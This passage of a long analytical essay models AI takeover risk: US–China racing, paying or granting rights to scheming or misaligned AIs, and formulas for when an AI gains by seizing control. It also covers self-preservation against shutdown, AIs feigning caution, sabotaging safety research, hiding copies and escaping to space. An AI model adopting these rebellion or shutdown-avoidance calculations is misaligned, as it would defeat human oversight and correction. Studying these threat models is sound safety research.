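They reply that this leaves out much of the danger of racing, including accidents, misuse and preventive war. Suppose these dangers reduce the payoff of any side that races by 1.5. Racing alone is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 from holding back together. But each side still does better by racing if the other races (0.5 against 0), so each needs good evidence that the other has stopped.

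*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model that includes uncertainty, each side's capacity and the size of the winner's advantage. It finds that a moratorium can serve a superpower's own interests only under certain conditions, and that the room for one currently looks limited. Middle powers could help by making the dangers of a race clearer or helping to verify a pause.

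### How a leader could show restraint

Forethought's last line of defence is a superintelligence that refuses to crush other states, whatever its government orders. The United States could still become enormously rich, so it might give up little that it wanted. But the refusal would be binding only if the American government could not retrain the AI, replace it or destroy the data centres it ran on. So the government would have to hand military and political power to the AI permanently, which many Americans would think insane. Other countries would find the arrangement very hard to verify, because they would need to know who would win a struggle between the AI and the people trying to overrule it.

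Patell and Guest consider a wider range of ways for the United States to show that it would not "trample" its adversaries, that is, use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. A promise made today could later be broken, because penalties for breaking it that seem large now may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger, and because the country's leaders or their aims may change.

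A leader can't prove its good intentions by spending money, because an aggressive leader could match any payment that a restrained one would make. Suppose a preventive war would cost the leader 2, and dominating its rivals would be worth 6 to an aggressive leader but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained leader would pay up to 2 to avoid the war, while the aggressive leader would pay up to 8, because it would avoid the war and then get to dominate.

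A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its promise is more useful. In this example it would have to be at least 6. Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be that large, because voters may not mind if their government deceives an adversary, and a country with overwhelming power needs foreign goodwill less.

Patell and Guest suggest several measures the United States could take without new technology. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave. Congress could demand a larger say in any first strike, but it would have to word the law carefully. One earlier bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it could have missed an AI-enabled strike, which might involve no soldiers and be over within hours.

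They also describe more speculative mechanisms:

- **Escrow:** the United States keeps many of its AI chips in another country and uses them remotely. The host can seize or destroy them if the United States attacks.
- **Active shields:** weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked.
- **Automatic degradation:** a system that cuts the power to important military data centres, for example, if it detects an American first strike.

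All three face serious problems. An aggressive leader might recapture its chips, and both sides would have reasons to fool the sensors. Other countries would also have to check that the United States was not secretly building AI or weapons without the restrictions. An AI that nobody can change would be dangerous if its developers had made a mistake.

But a leader may not need to offer complete proof, because its rivals will be unsure whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the leader will get one and whether it would use it to trample them. Suppose the country in the earlier example, which has a 40% chance of winning a war now, will keep 40% of the stake for ever unless the leader tramples it, in which case it will lose everything from the next period on. If x is the chance of being trampled, peace is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 4 × (1 − x), or 4 − 3.6x. Fighting is worth 3.5, so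 the country attacks only if x is above about 14%.

If it gives each of the three conditions a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, x is 21.6% and it attacks. If it gives each a 50% chance, x is 12.5% and it doesn't attack. Modest reassurance or alarm could therefore determine whether there is a war.

By Patell and Guest's argument, the United States has a reason to reassure China, which might attack, but much less reason to reassure a middle power that can't. Middle powers would gain most from rules that protect every country's sovereignty, because the United States might adopt such rules to calm China. Forethought advises middle powers to start asking now for openness about the model specifications of AI used in the American government, and for military AI that obeys international law, because their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

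## Proposals to pay or protect weak AI systems so that they do not rebel

A company that develops an AI owns it and can retrain or delete it at will. An AI whose goals differ from its developer's therefore has little to lose by rebelling. Several researchers propose giving these AIs something to lose, such as a wage, legal rights, or something inexpensive that they want. The AI would have a modest place in a world that humans still controlled.

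### Why $394 could outweigh an even chance of everything

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests training AIs to dislike gambling with resources. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Even if it were misaligned, meaning that it had goals its developer didn't intend, it would prefer a small, safe payment to a risky attempt to seize everything.

The proposed utility function, which measures how much the AI values having w dollars, is

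u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

The AI's utility starts at 0 and rises quickly at first, but never reaches 1. Having $100 is worth 0.63, $394 is worth 0.98, and owning the universe is worth almost exactly 1. This AI is close to a bounded-goal agent, because a few hundred dollars gives it nearly all the utility it could have.

Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that failure would leave it with nothing. Humans offer it x dollars to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay.

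1. Rebelling is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.
2. Cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)).
3. Cooperating is better if 1 − e^(−0.01x) is greater than 0.5/0.51, which means that e^(−0.01x) must be less than 1/51.
4. Taking logarithms, x must be greater than 100 × ln 51, or about 393.2.

An offer of $394 is therefore enough. More generally, let t be the probability the AI assigns to being paid and s the probability it assigns to a successful rebellion. Cooperating is better if t × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than s. The part in brackets is always below 1, so a large enough payment will work if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully (t > s), and no payment will work otherwise.

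A risk-neutral AI values every extra unit of resources equally. It would want more than half of all resources to give up a 50% chance of taking everything, even if it were certain of being paid. If it thought the chance of payment was 51%, it would want 0.5/0.51, or about 98%, of all resources. An AI that received so much might soon be able to take the rest, and it would have good reason to doubt the offer.

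The table applies the same formulas to other cases.

| Chance of being paid | Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment a risk-averse AI needs | Share a risk-neutral AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | $70 | 50% |
| 90% | 2% | $3 | 2.2% |
| 90% | 50% | $82 | 56% |
| 51% | 50% | $394 | 98% |
| 50% | 60% | No sum is enough | More than everything |

The $394 is the present value of all future payments, equal to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts the future at 10% a year. Forethought recommends paying far more than this, in case the developer has misjudged the AI and because the AI's welfare might matter morally.

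The AI doesn't become bolder as it gets richer. If it already has A dollars, the value it places on every possible gain shrinks by the same factor, e^(−0.01A), so it ranks its options as before. But a developer could make an AI too cautious. With 0.1 in place of 0.01 in the formula, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. A much less cautious AI would still be affordable. With 0.000001 in the formula, it would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could be less than its work is worth.

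The main doubt is whether training AIs to be risk-averse would work, because nobody can safely test it by offering an AI a real chance to take over the world. Forethought suggests training on gambles with prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. Its early experiments found that risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to enormous ones. But a misaligned AI could pretend to be cautious until it had a real opportunity. Forethought hopes that caution is simple enough to teach before the AI can deceive in this way.

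### Deals with AIs that already work against their developers

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes deals that could work even if the AI is not risk-averse. A schemer is an AI that pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own goals. An early schemer has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, and more capable models will soon replace it. It can still do harm by sabotaging safety research or not reporting security holes that a later AI could use. The developer would pay it to stop and to reveal what it knows.

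Such a deal can benefit both sides even if the AI is risk-neutral. Suppose that the AI has a 1% chance of controlling the future, while humans have a 60% chance of keeping control without its help and a 70% chance with it. Humans offer the AI 3% of future resources, and the AI thinks there is a 75% chance that they will pay if they stay in control. For the AI, the deal is worth 0.7 × 0.75 × 3%, or about 1.6%, compared with 1% without a deal. Humans can expect to keep 0.7 × 97%, or about 68%, compared with 60% without a deal.

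The early schemer could instead help the later AI and hope for a reward, much as some weak states join a rising power. Redwood Research thinks this is usually a worse bet, because the later AI may have quite different goals and can't agree to anything before it exists.

An AI can't sign a contract, so the developer would donate the AI's payment to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI. Most of the money would probably stay in escrow until humans had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept the deal.

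Negotiating is dangerous for the AI, because it may reveal its aims and then forget the conversation, while the developer remembers. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the law professor Peter Salib points out that an AI's confession may prompt its developer to modify it or keep it out of use. The article also notes that offering $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming could encourage an AI to scheme and save the evidence to collect the payment.

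### Giving an AI the cheap things it wants

The essay on cheaply satisfied preferences, also from Redwood Research, argues that developers should consider fulfilling them. An AI might, for example, want high scores from the system that grades its work. The developer could give the AI the top score every time, as long as it hadn't been caught undermining human control. People who can eat without stealing are less likely to steal, and the hope is that AIs would likewise be less likely to undermine human control if they could get what they wanted without doing so.

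To find out how much is enough, the developer would let the AI choose between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99% chance of the cheap thing it most wanted, then adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI had no preference. An AI that wants only cheap things should then rebel only if its chance of success is greater than 0.99 times the chance that the developer keeps paying. If it thinks there is an 80% chance of continued payment, it would need more than about a 79% chance of success.

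Finding out what an AI wants may be difficult. In the essay's trial of the procedure, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own. An AI might also hide a larger goal. Satisfying its small wants could then free it to concentrate on that goal, just as well-fed subjects who hate their government have more energy for revolt.

### Rights that a court could enforce

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) proposes giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them (tort rights). Corporations already have such rights, although nobody thinks they are conscious.

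The argument starts from a prisoner's dilemma. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

A right not to be shut down would not solve this problem, in their view. Humans would lose roughly as much from it as the AI would gain, so the AI would expect them to abolish it eventually. A contract not to attack each other would also fail, because a successful attack could leave no court to enforce it and nobody to sue.

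Courts can enforce small trades, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that adding it would generally just mean more trades. But if each round counts 99.9% as much as the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3/(1 − 0.999) = 3,000, and attacking is still better. Trading is better only if each round counts more than 99.94% as much as the last, which is plausible if trades are very frequent.

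The rights make peace possible but do not guarantee it, because attacking is still the best response to an attack, yielding 1,000 instead of nothing. If future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice for a side only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is below 50%.

The proposal covers AIs of moderate power, which could win or lose a conflict with humans. It gives humans no safety reason to grant rights to an AI they can switch off. Middle powers have a similar problem, because a country far ahead in AI may have no safety reason to make concessions to them.

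A weak AI also risks losing its value as a trading partner when its developer releases a better model. Property rights would help by letting the AI keep what it had already earned.

### Who would keep the promise

The proposals differ most in what an AI could do if humans cheated it.

| Proposal | Who keeps the promise | What a cheated AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Wages for risk-averse AIs | The developer, perhaps backed by a charitable trust or the courts | Stop cooperating, or appeal to the trust or court if there is one |
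| Deals with early schemers | The developer and the foundation's trustees | Ask the trustees to act against the developer, but do little if the trustees betray it |
| Satisfying cheap preferences | The developer alone | Work badly or rebel |
| Contract, property and tort rights | The courts | Sue, unless the government has abolished its rights |

Legal rights would in theory protect AI systems the most, but they would require new laws. A developer could immediately start satisfying those AI preferences that take few resources to satisfy, but nobody could prevent it from stopping later.

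All these remedies require the AI to know that someone has cheated it. The Tlaxcalans could petition the Spanish Crown for three centuries because they remembered what they had done for Cortés and kept the documents. A developer controls almost everything its model sees and remembers, so the AI might never learn that a payment didn't arrive. An independent foundation could help by keeping records that the developer can't alter.

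### Distrust and rival bidders

Developers often lie to their models, for example by testing them in invented emergencies to see whether they will misbehave. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told Transformer that developers have a particular incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment, so AIs will be wary of deals. One proposed remedy is an honesty policy. The developer would attach a special tag to genuine offers, never use that tag for anything false, and compensate AIs it had deceived in safety tests.

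Small payments also help, because the developer can make them many times and build a record of paying. A weak AI needs little trust in the developer to accept a deal. If its rebellion would have a 2% chance of success, it only needs to think that its chance of being paid is slightly higher than 2%. Distrust is a bigger obstacle with an AI that has a good chance of winning.

If a developer can buy an AI's loyalty for a few hundred dollars, someone else might buy it too. Forethought replies that its risk-averse AI cares more about an offer's credibility than its size. It would prefer a 51% chance of $394 from its developer to a 50% chance of the whole universe from a stranger. The AI also has reason to suspect that the stranger's offer is a test.

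But this puts a developer at a disadvantage if the AI trusts it less than the stranger. If the AI gave the stranger a 60% chance of paying, the stranger could outbid the developer's $394 with $180. If the developer raised its offer to $4,000, the stranger would need to offer only about $190. A better reputation for paying would protect the developer more than a larger offer.

### Would a deal only delay the attempt?

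Payment will not deter an AI that is more confident of winning a rebellion than of being paid. Suppose the developer offers the risk-averse AI $800, which would give it 99.97% of the utility it could ever have, and the AI is 95% sure of receiving the money. It will still rebel if its chance of success is above about 95%, and a larger payment would make almost no difference.

Forethought and Redwood Research both accept that payment will eventually stop working. Until then, they want weaker AIs to help, especially with research on how to give stronger ones the right goals. The weaker AI might be the same system earlier in its training, when it can't tell whether an apparent chance to escape is a test.

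An AI that expects to grow stronger may collect its wages and wait to rebel. One response is to pay it for work that makes its own rebellion less likely to succeed. Suppose that it is sure of being paid and that a piece of safety research would lower its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. Forethought calculates that the risk-averse AI would do this work for $1.99, while a risk-neutral one would want almost 2% of the universe. The AI would be giving up its power to resist a little at a time, as the defender does in Fearon's model of territorial bargaining. Once that power was gone, humans would have less reason to keep paying the AI.

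Some critics would rather see reckless AIs attempt a takeover early and fail, because a failed attempt would alarm the world more than a confession the developer paid for. They may be right that a failed attempt would be more convincing evidence, but their approach means accepting the risk that an attempt succeeds.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic has made promises to its models that are much more modest than these proposals. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them, but did not commit to acting on what they said. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says it will explain its reasoning to Claude and seek Claude's feedback on major decisions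 that might affect it.

Anthropic's commitments to Claude are not payment for cooperating, and Claude could not sue if Anthropic broke them. Storing a retired model's weights makes it possible to revive the model later. This is valuable to an AI that wants to exist again, but an AI can't work toward a goal in the outside world while it is in storage.

Researchers have also tested a real payment. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked. In some versions, an objection could also earn up to $4,000 for causes of the model's choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish. The experiment shows that a developer can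 make a small promise to a model and keep it, but not that payment would stop a model with a real chance of taking over.

### Protection from everyone else

Most of these proposals aim to stop the AI from attacking humans. But an AI may also have reason to fear a thief, a hostile government or another AI, and this fear can undermine the deal with its developer.

Suppose the risk-averse AI has a 50% chance of a successful takeover and a 60% chance of being paid. A payment of $180 is enough to prevent a rebellion. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that an outsider will destroy the AI before it can use the money, and that taking over would remove this danger. Its chance of using the payment falls to 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. No payment will work, because this is below the 50% chance of a successful takeover. An AI that would otherwise accept the payment could therefore rebel to protect itself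 from the outsider.

Forethought considers the related worry that a risk-averse AI might seize power to prevent a catastrophe. It replies that the AI could spend its wages on making the catastrophe less severe, which such an AI values almost as much as preventing it. This reply fails if the catastrophe is the loss of the AI and its money. Frequent payments that the AI can spend immediately would reduce this danger compared with holding its money in escrow for years.

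The AI could not defend itself on 10 cents a day. Even if it had more money, buying defences could look like preparation for a rebellion, and Forethought expects developers to shut down AIs that spend suspiciously. The AI would therefore depend on its developer for shelter, as Iceland depends on its allies. A developer has good commercial reasons to guard its best model from thieves, but weaker reasons to guard an old one.

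Legal rights would give the AI more protection from outsiders. It could sue anyone who damaged it, pay to keep copies of itself in several places, or hire a security company. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should own their weights and the computing resources they need to exist, and argues that this would protect them from each other as well as from humans. But a court could do little about an attack by a foreign government.

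An AI with secure legal ownership of its weights might also be harder to switch off in an emergency. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that rights need not be absolute. Courts already weigh conflicting human rights and could weigh an AI's rights against human safety in the same way. The AI would be entitled to due process but could still be shut down.

If an AI's goal lies outside itself, it may not need to survive to achieve it. An AI that wanted only to keep one car red could pay a foundation to look after the car permanently. If it trusted the foundation, it would have much less reason to fear deletion.

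## Whether an AI with bounded goals could be safe without being strongest

An AI that wants one red car may never find a foundation it trusts enough to look after it. If Anyone Builds It argues that such an AI would go on seeking resources without limit, for any of three reasons:

- It may want other things as well. A person can have enough oxygen but can nearly always use more money, and if even one of an AI's wants has no limit, the AI can never have enough.
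- It can never be completely certain that the car is red, so it can always spend more on checking.
- It may want the car to stay red until the end of time, and so build defences against aliens who might arrive in millions of years.

These reasons show that the AI would take more resources if doing so carried no risk. The book is about a superintelligence that could easily overpower everyone, so it could take them at almost no risk. A weak AI would risk losing the car if it tried.

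Suppose the AI is 99.9% certain that the car is red. All the resources in the universe could raise that certainty by at most 0.1 percentage points. If it would lose the car in a failed takeover, it should attempt one only if it is more than 99.9% sure of winning. Adding a small desire for something unlimited changes little. If the car and other things that take few resources give the AI 99% of the satisfaction it could ever have, it should still attempt a takeover only if its chance of winning is above 99%. An AI that cared mainly about something unlimited would not have a bounded goal.

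The wish to protect the car for ever is harder to dismiss. If the AI has a 0.5% chance of losing the car each year, about the rate at which recognised states disappeared before 1945, it can expect about 200 more years with a red car. If it wants a million years, and a takeover would remove all danger, even a 2% chance of success gives it 20,000 years on average, so it should gamble. If it wants only 50 years, keeping the peace gives it about 44 of them on average and the gamble gives it one. A goal that needs few resources each year is therefore safely bounded only if it also has a time limit, or if the AI cares much less about the distant future than about the near future.

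### Whether dominance would make it safer

Even an AI that wants to guard a car forever needs dominance to be safe, but that doesn't mean a bid for dominance would make it safer. If the bid has a 2% chance of success, it is worth making only if dominance would cut the yearly risk more than fiftyfold, from 0.5% to below 0.01%. In the Second World War, Germany's and Japan's bids for more power united enough enemies to defeat them.

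*Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes how an AI might avoid this. It would hide copies of itself, build its own factories through people who didn't know whom they were working for, and only then remove humanity's ability to interfere or to create rival AIs. Alternatively, it might become so strong that no later superintelligence could trouble it, although the text concedes that this may be impossible if some attacks always take substantial resources to defend against. Discovery could ruin the plan at any point before it was complete, so a weak AI would be in most danger while trying to make itself safe.

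Bounded goals do less to answer another part of the book's argument. Humans may soon build a stronger AI that wants the car's metal, and this deadline might push an existing AI to act too early. Even an AI that wanted little for itself would then be fighting out of fear of what others will build.

*What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?* raises a different worry, that an AI too lazy to pursue certainty itself might build a tireless one to do the work. But building it would alarm others as much as any other bid for power, and the new AI might turn on its maker if their goals differed slightly.

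Humans may also fear an AI whose goals they know can be satisfied. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that "enough" could mean a whole galaxy, and that an AI could destroy humanity incidentally while gathering resources on Earth. People have endangered chimpanzees this way, mostly by taking their land and wood. A weak AI could be endangered the same way if a stronger actor wanted the computers it ran on.

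### When seizing control pays

Saklakov gives an exact criterion for when an AI does better by seizing control. The AI earns a reward r in each step that it runs. It values the next step's reward at γ times the current one's, where γ is the discount factor. In each step, humans shut it down for good with probability p.

1. Staying under human control is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)), because discounting and the risk of shutdown both shrink each later reward.
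2. Seizing control costs C and takes up one step, in which the AI earns nothing. Afterwards it earns r in every step without any risk, which is worth γr/(1 − γ).
3. The AI therefore does better to seize control if −C + γr/(1 − γ) is greater than r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

If r is 1 and the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, a discount factor of 0.99 gives the earlier result that seizing control is worthwhile if its cost, C, is below about 49 (more exactly, 48.75). With a discount factor of 0.9, seizing control is worth 9 − C and staying is worth 9.17, so the AI should stay even if C is zero. It discounts the future too heavily to give up one step's reward. At this level of risk, seizing control with C at zero becomes worthwhile at a discount factor of about 0.91.

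For other chances of shutdown, the table gives the highest cost at which seizing control is worthwhile. A negative number means seizing control is never worthwhile.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.8 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 48.75 | −0.17 |
| 0.1% | 8.0 | −0.9 |
| 0.01% | −0.02 | −1.0 |

Humans can therefore make even a patient AI peaceful by becoming very unlikely to shut it down. But if they grow suspicious and the chance of shutdown rises from 0.1% to 1%, the AI will accept losses six times as large to escape. Saklakov notes this feedback, which is another instance of the security dilemma, but leaves it out of the equations.

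All these figures assume that the takeover is certain to succeed. If failure means shutdown, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 2% chance of success should attempt a takeover only if its chance of being shut down at each step is about 50% or more. Weak AIs are therefore most dangerous when they expect to be switched off very soon. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that an AI that knows a new version will replace it may act urgently without being sure of its plan.

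A time limit on the goal helps here too. Suppose the patient AI's goal covers only ten steps of reward, with a 1% chance of shutdown at each step. Staying is worth 9.15, and seizing control is worth 8.56 even if it takes no resources and is certain to work.

### Whether agents seek power at all

Saklakov also claims that an AI with almost any reward function would try to prevent its own shutdown, unless its designers had made it averse to harming humans. This claim rests on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. The theorem concerns an agent choosing between states that leave different numbers of options open, with shutdown leaving only one. For any set of rewards, at least as many ways of assigning them to states favour the choice with more options as favour the choice with fewer.

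In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about real AIs from this. Suppose that engineers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the AI could move around in but never leave. Dreamland has more options than the outside world, so by the same theorem most reward functions would favour going there. If, as one could object, a clever AI would see Dreamland as little different from being shut down, then we can't predict what the AI will do from the number of states, and the original argument fails too.

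Thorstad also objects to treating every swapped set of rewards as something that could easily have happened. A person who helps an old lady across the street would rob her if the values they placed on helping and robbing were exchanged. But upbringing makes some values much more likely than others, so it doesn't follow that most helpful people are lucky not to be robbers. Training may do the same for AIs. As evidence, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model recognised a terrible plan when somebody described it, but it is weaker evidence about what an AI would do with real power.

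Thorstad's objections weaken the claim that nearly every AI would seek power, but they don't affect the criterion itself, which applies to any AI that receives a steady reward while it runs and nothing once it is off. An AI that has to keep running to guard its car would meet it.

Tarsney gives a reason to think a bounded-goal agent would want a particular kind of power. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and can choose between two abilities. A veto lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

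An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes prefers the veto, which guarantees it a good result, while the boost gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that is happy with just one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. So power alone is often not enough to predict what an agent will choose.

The red-car AI accepts any future in which nobody touches the car, so it should mainly want the power to block threats to the car. Small states have often sought the same kind of power, as when Switzerland prepared to blow up its railway tunnels if invaded. But an AI that could block every threat to its goal could probably also block its own shutdown, and humans would be reluctant to allow that.

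Near-absolute power would include the power to veto any decision, so it could tempt even an agent that is easy to satisfy. Tarsney adds two exceptions: agents whose prospects are already very good, and agents that would lose a lot by seeking power. In a world with many strong actors, an agent that seeks more power may also lose its quiet life.

### Why Goldstein expects war

An AI that prefers peace could still end up in a war. Goldstein argues that war is likely between humans and AIs of roughly equal power, even if both sides are rational, because they will struggle to agree on who would win, trust each other's promises, and keep a war limited.

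Suppose a war would destroy 20% of what the two sides are fighting over. The AIs think they have a 50% chance of winning, so they expect to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% by fighting. Humans think they have a 90% chance, so they expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. No division can satisfy both, because the two shares add up to 112%. If they agreed about the odds, the shares would add up to 80%, leaving 20% to bargain over.

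Goldstein expects disagreements like this for three reasons. AIs and humans may analyse the same evidence differently. Many people will assume that AIs can only ever be obedient tools, and so will think that victory is certain. AIs also make decisions much faster than people, which makes the course of a war hard to predict.

An AI that knows it is weak has less room to disagree with humans about who would win a war. If it gives itself a 2% chance of winning and humans are certain they would win, the two estimates add up to only 102%. A deal is then possible as long as a war would destroy more than about 2% of what is at stake. But humans might lose far less than that by deleting a weak AI, in which case they have no reason to offer it a deal.

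The problem of trust comes mainly from growth. AI systems improve as developers train them with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may learn to improve themselves. Jumps are more dangerous than steady growth because they leave no time for a series of small concessions. Goldstein's example is Israel, which bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 before Iraq could build a bomb. The same fear of a rival gaining power could make it hard to agree on whether an AI may improve itself, since even a limited right to do so would shift the balance of power.

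Bengio and colleagues expect a self-preserving AI to keep a deal with humans only until it is strong enough to take over. An agent with bounded goals would have less reason to break the deal, and could offer not to grow at all. This offer resembles Goldstein's proposal to cap AI capabilities. It would be worth little unless humans could check that the agent was keeping to it, and the agent might regret it if its rivals kept growing.

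Once a war has started, the two sides need obvious limits that each expects the other to respect. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. Coastlines, national borders and the ban on poison gas have all been focal points. Goldstein models the choice as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. If the chance that the other side holds back is x, holding back is worth 0.4x and total war is worth 0.3x + 0.1(1 − x), so a side should hold back only if x is above 50%.

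Humans reach that level of trust partly because they can retaliate in kind. Both sides in a human war have cities and civilians, so each can spare the other's in the hope of protecting its own. AIs may have neither, and some of their data centres may be in human cities. Humans and AIs would then struggle to find limits that protected both.

Goldstein suggests that AIs could organise themselves gradually, beginning with strikes and moving on to shared police forces and taxes. A single weak AI with modest goals might take no part in this and still be harmed in a war between humans and other AIs. Humans might shut down every data centre they could reach, regardless of which AIs were running there, much as Germany marched through Belgium to reach France.

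### Leaving instead of fighting

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, proposes that an advanced AI could escape human control by moving into space. Machines need no air or farmland, and Mars probably has most of the materials that heavy industry requires. The AI would at first depend on Earth for computer chips and precision tools, but would gradually make more of these itself until it no longer needed Earth. Potapov thinks this could take from a few decades to a century.

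This prospect changes each part of Saklakov's comparison. Humans become less able to shut the AI down as its industry moves off Earth. In the meantime, the AI gains more from cooperating with them, because it can use their factories. An early attack would harm the AI more, because it would lose access to those factories while it still needed them.

Potapov gives no figures, but an example illustrates the effect. Suppose an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 faces a 1% chance of shutdown in each of the next 20 steps and none afterwards. Cooperating is worth 83.5, compared with about 50 if the risk never ended. Seizing control is worthwhile only if the AI loses less than about 15 in value by doing so, compared with almost 49 under permanent risk. If a failed takeover means shutdown, the AI needs an 84% chance of success instead of 51%. If independence is 100 steps away, cooperating is worth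 only 57, so a distant prospect of independence does little to discourage a takeover.

Humans would also have to let the AI leave. They might attack before it finished building an independent machine economy because they feared the result, and Potapov accepts that neither side could easily prove its good intentions. Once the AI was independent, attacking Earth would be less risky for it. Potapov replies that it would have less reason to attack, because it would no longer need Earth's resources or fear being switched off. How the AI would then choose to treat people remains an unsolved problem.

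*If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI with unlimited wants wouldn't have to choose between the resources of Earth and those of space, because it could take both. Trade might not protect humans either. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* points out that Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land may have been worth more to the Europeans than the trade.

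These objections are weaker if the AI's wants are limited, since it would have no use for both Earth and space. But leaving Earth would be especially hard for a weak AI. It couldn't build a space industry without help, and a stronger AI could follow it. If its goal concerned a particular car on Earth, it would also have to take the car with it.

### How AI agents differ from states

Small states have survived in conditions that AI agents may not share. The table compares the two.

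| | States | AI agents | Effect on a weak AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of growth | Usually slow | Possibly fast and sudden | Hurts |
| Territory | Fixed | Can copy themselves elsewhere, but need computers | Helps it hide, but gives it no border for others to respect |
| Value after capture | A conqueror gains land and industry, but has to govern | A captor can copy or retrain the AI | Hurts if its abilities are valuable |
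| Resistance | A population may resist for decades | No population, though copies might resist | Hurts |
| Protectors | Other states, often with similar fears | Mainly the developer | Hurts |
| Shared norms | A norm against conquest | No equivalent | Hurts |
| Intentions | Hard to check | Inspection may become possible | Could help a great deal |
| Recovery after loss | About half of the states that died violently came back | A saved copy can run again | Helps if somebody keeps a copy and wants to run it |

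Fast growth hurts a weak AI in two ways. Its rivals may fear what it could become, and they may become too strong for it to deter. But an AI whose needs stay fixed has one advantage over a state with growing ambitions. If the world economy grew a hundredfold, the single power plant supplying such an AI would be a hundred times smaller as a share of the total. The damage the AI could do to an attacker would shrink as a share by the same factor, so the AI would be as safe as before against an attacker that risked only its losses in the war. The danger comes from better weapons and defences, which reduce the absolute damage the AI can do.

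An AI can send copies of itself to other places, whereas Belgium could not move out of Germany's way. If an AI has ten hidden copies and its enemy has an independent 80% chance of finding each one, the enemy has only about an 11% chance of finding all ten. In practice, a search method that finds one copy may well find the others. The AI also has to run on computers that usually belong to somebody else, who can cut the power without fighting. Distance gives it little protection either. Goldstein notes that armies lose strength further from home, which helps to keep peace between distant states, but he sees no obvious parallel in a conflict with AIs.

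Capture is probably worse for an AI than for a state. Germany had to consider that the Swiss might destroy their tunnels, but an AI's threat to delete itself would do little to deter a captor that already has an older copy. The captor could also train the AI to serve it willingly, which no conqueror can do to a whole population. An AI with ordinary abilities and few computers has some protection, because a captor would gain little.

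An AI might ask stronger AIs, rather than humans, to protect it. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a coalition of superintelligences would not welcome new members, because the existing members would have to share their resources. This objection is weaker for an agent with bounded goals, since a newcomer that wanted a single power plant would take very little from the others. But it would also have little to offer, and the coalition would not depend on it as Spain depended on Tlaxcala in 1520.

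Humans could create some of the missing norms and borders. Goldstein suggests giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, and separating civilian AIs from military ones. Another idea, adapted from one the physicist Leo Szilard proposed for nuclear war in 1955, is to publish a list matching each human city to a particular computing cluster, so both sides would know in advance what they would lose by attacking.

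AIs have a clear advantage over states in recovering from defeat, because a saved AI could return exactly as it was, while Poland came back with a different population and different borders. But somebody has to keep the file and choose to run it, and by then it may be too late for the AI to achieve its goal.

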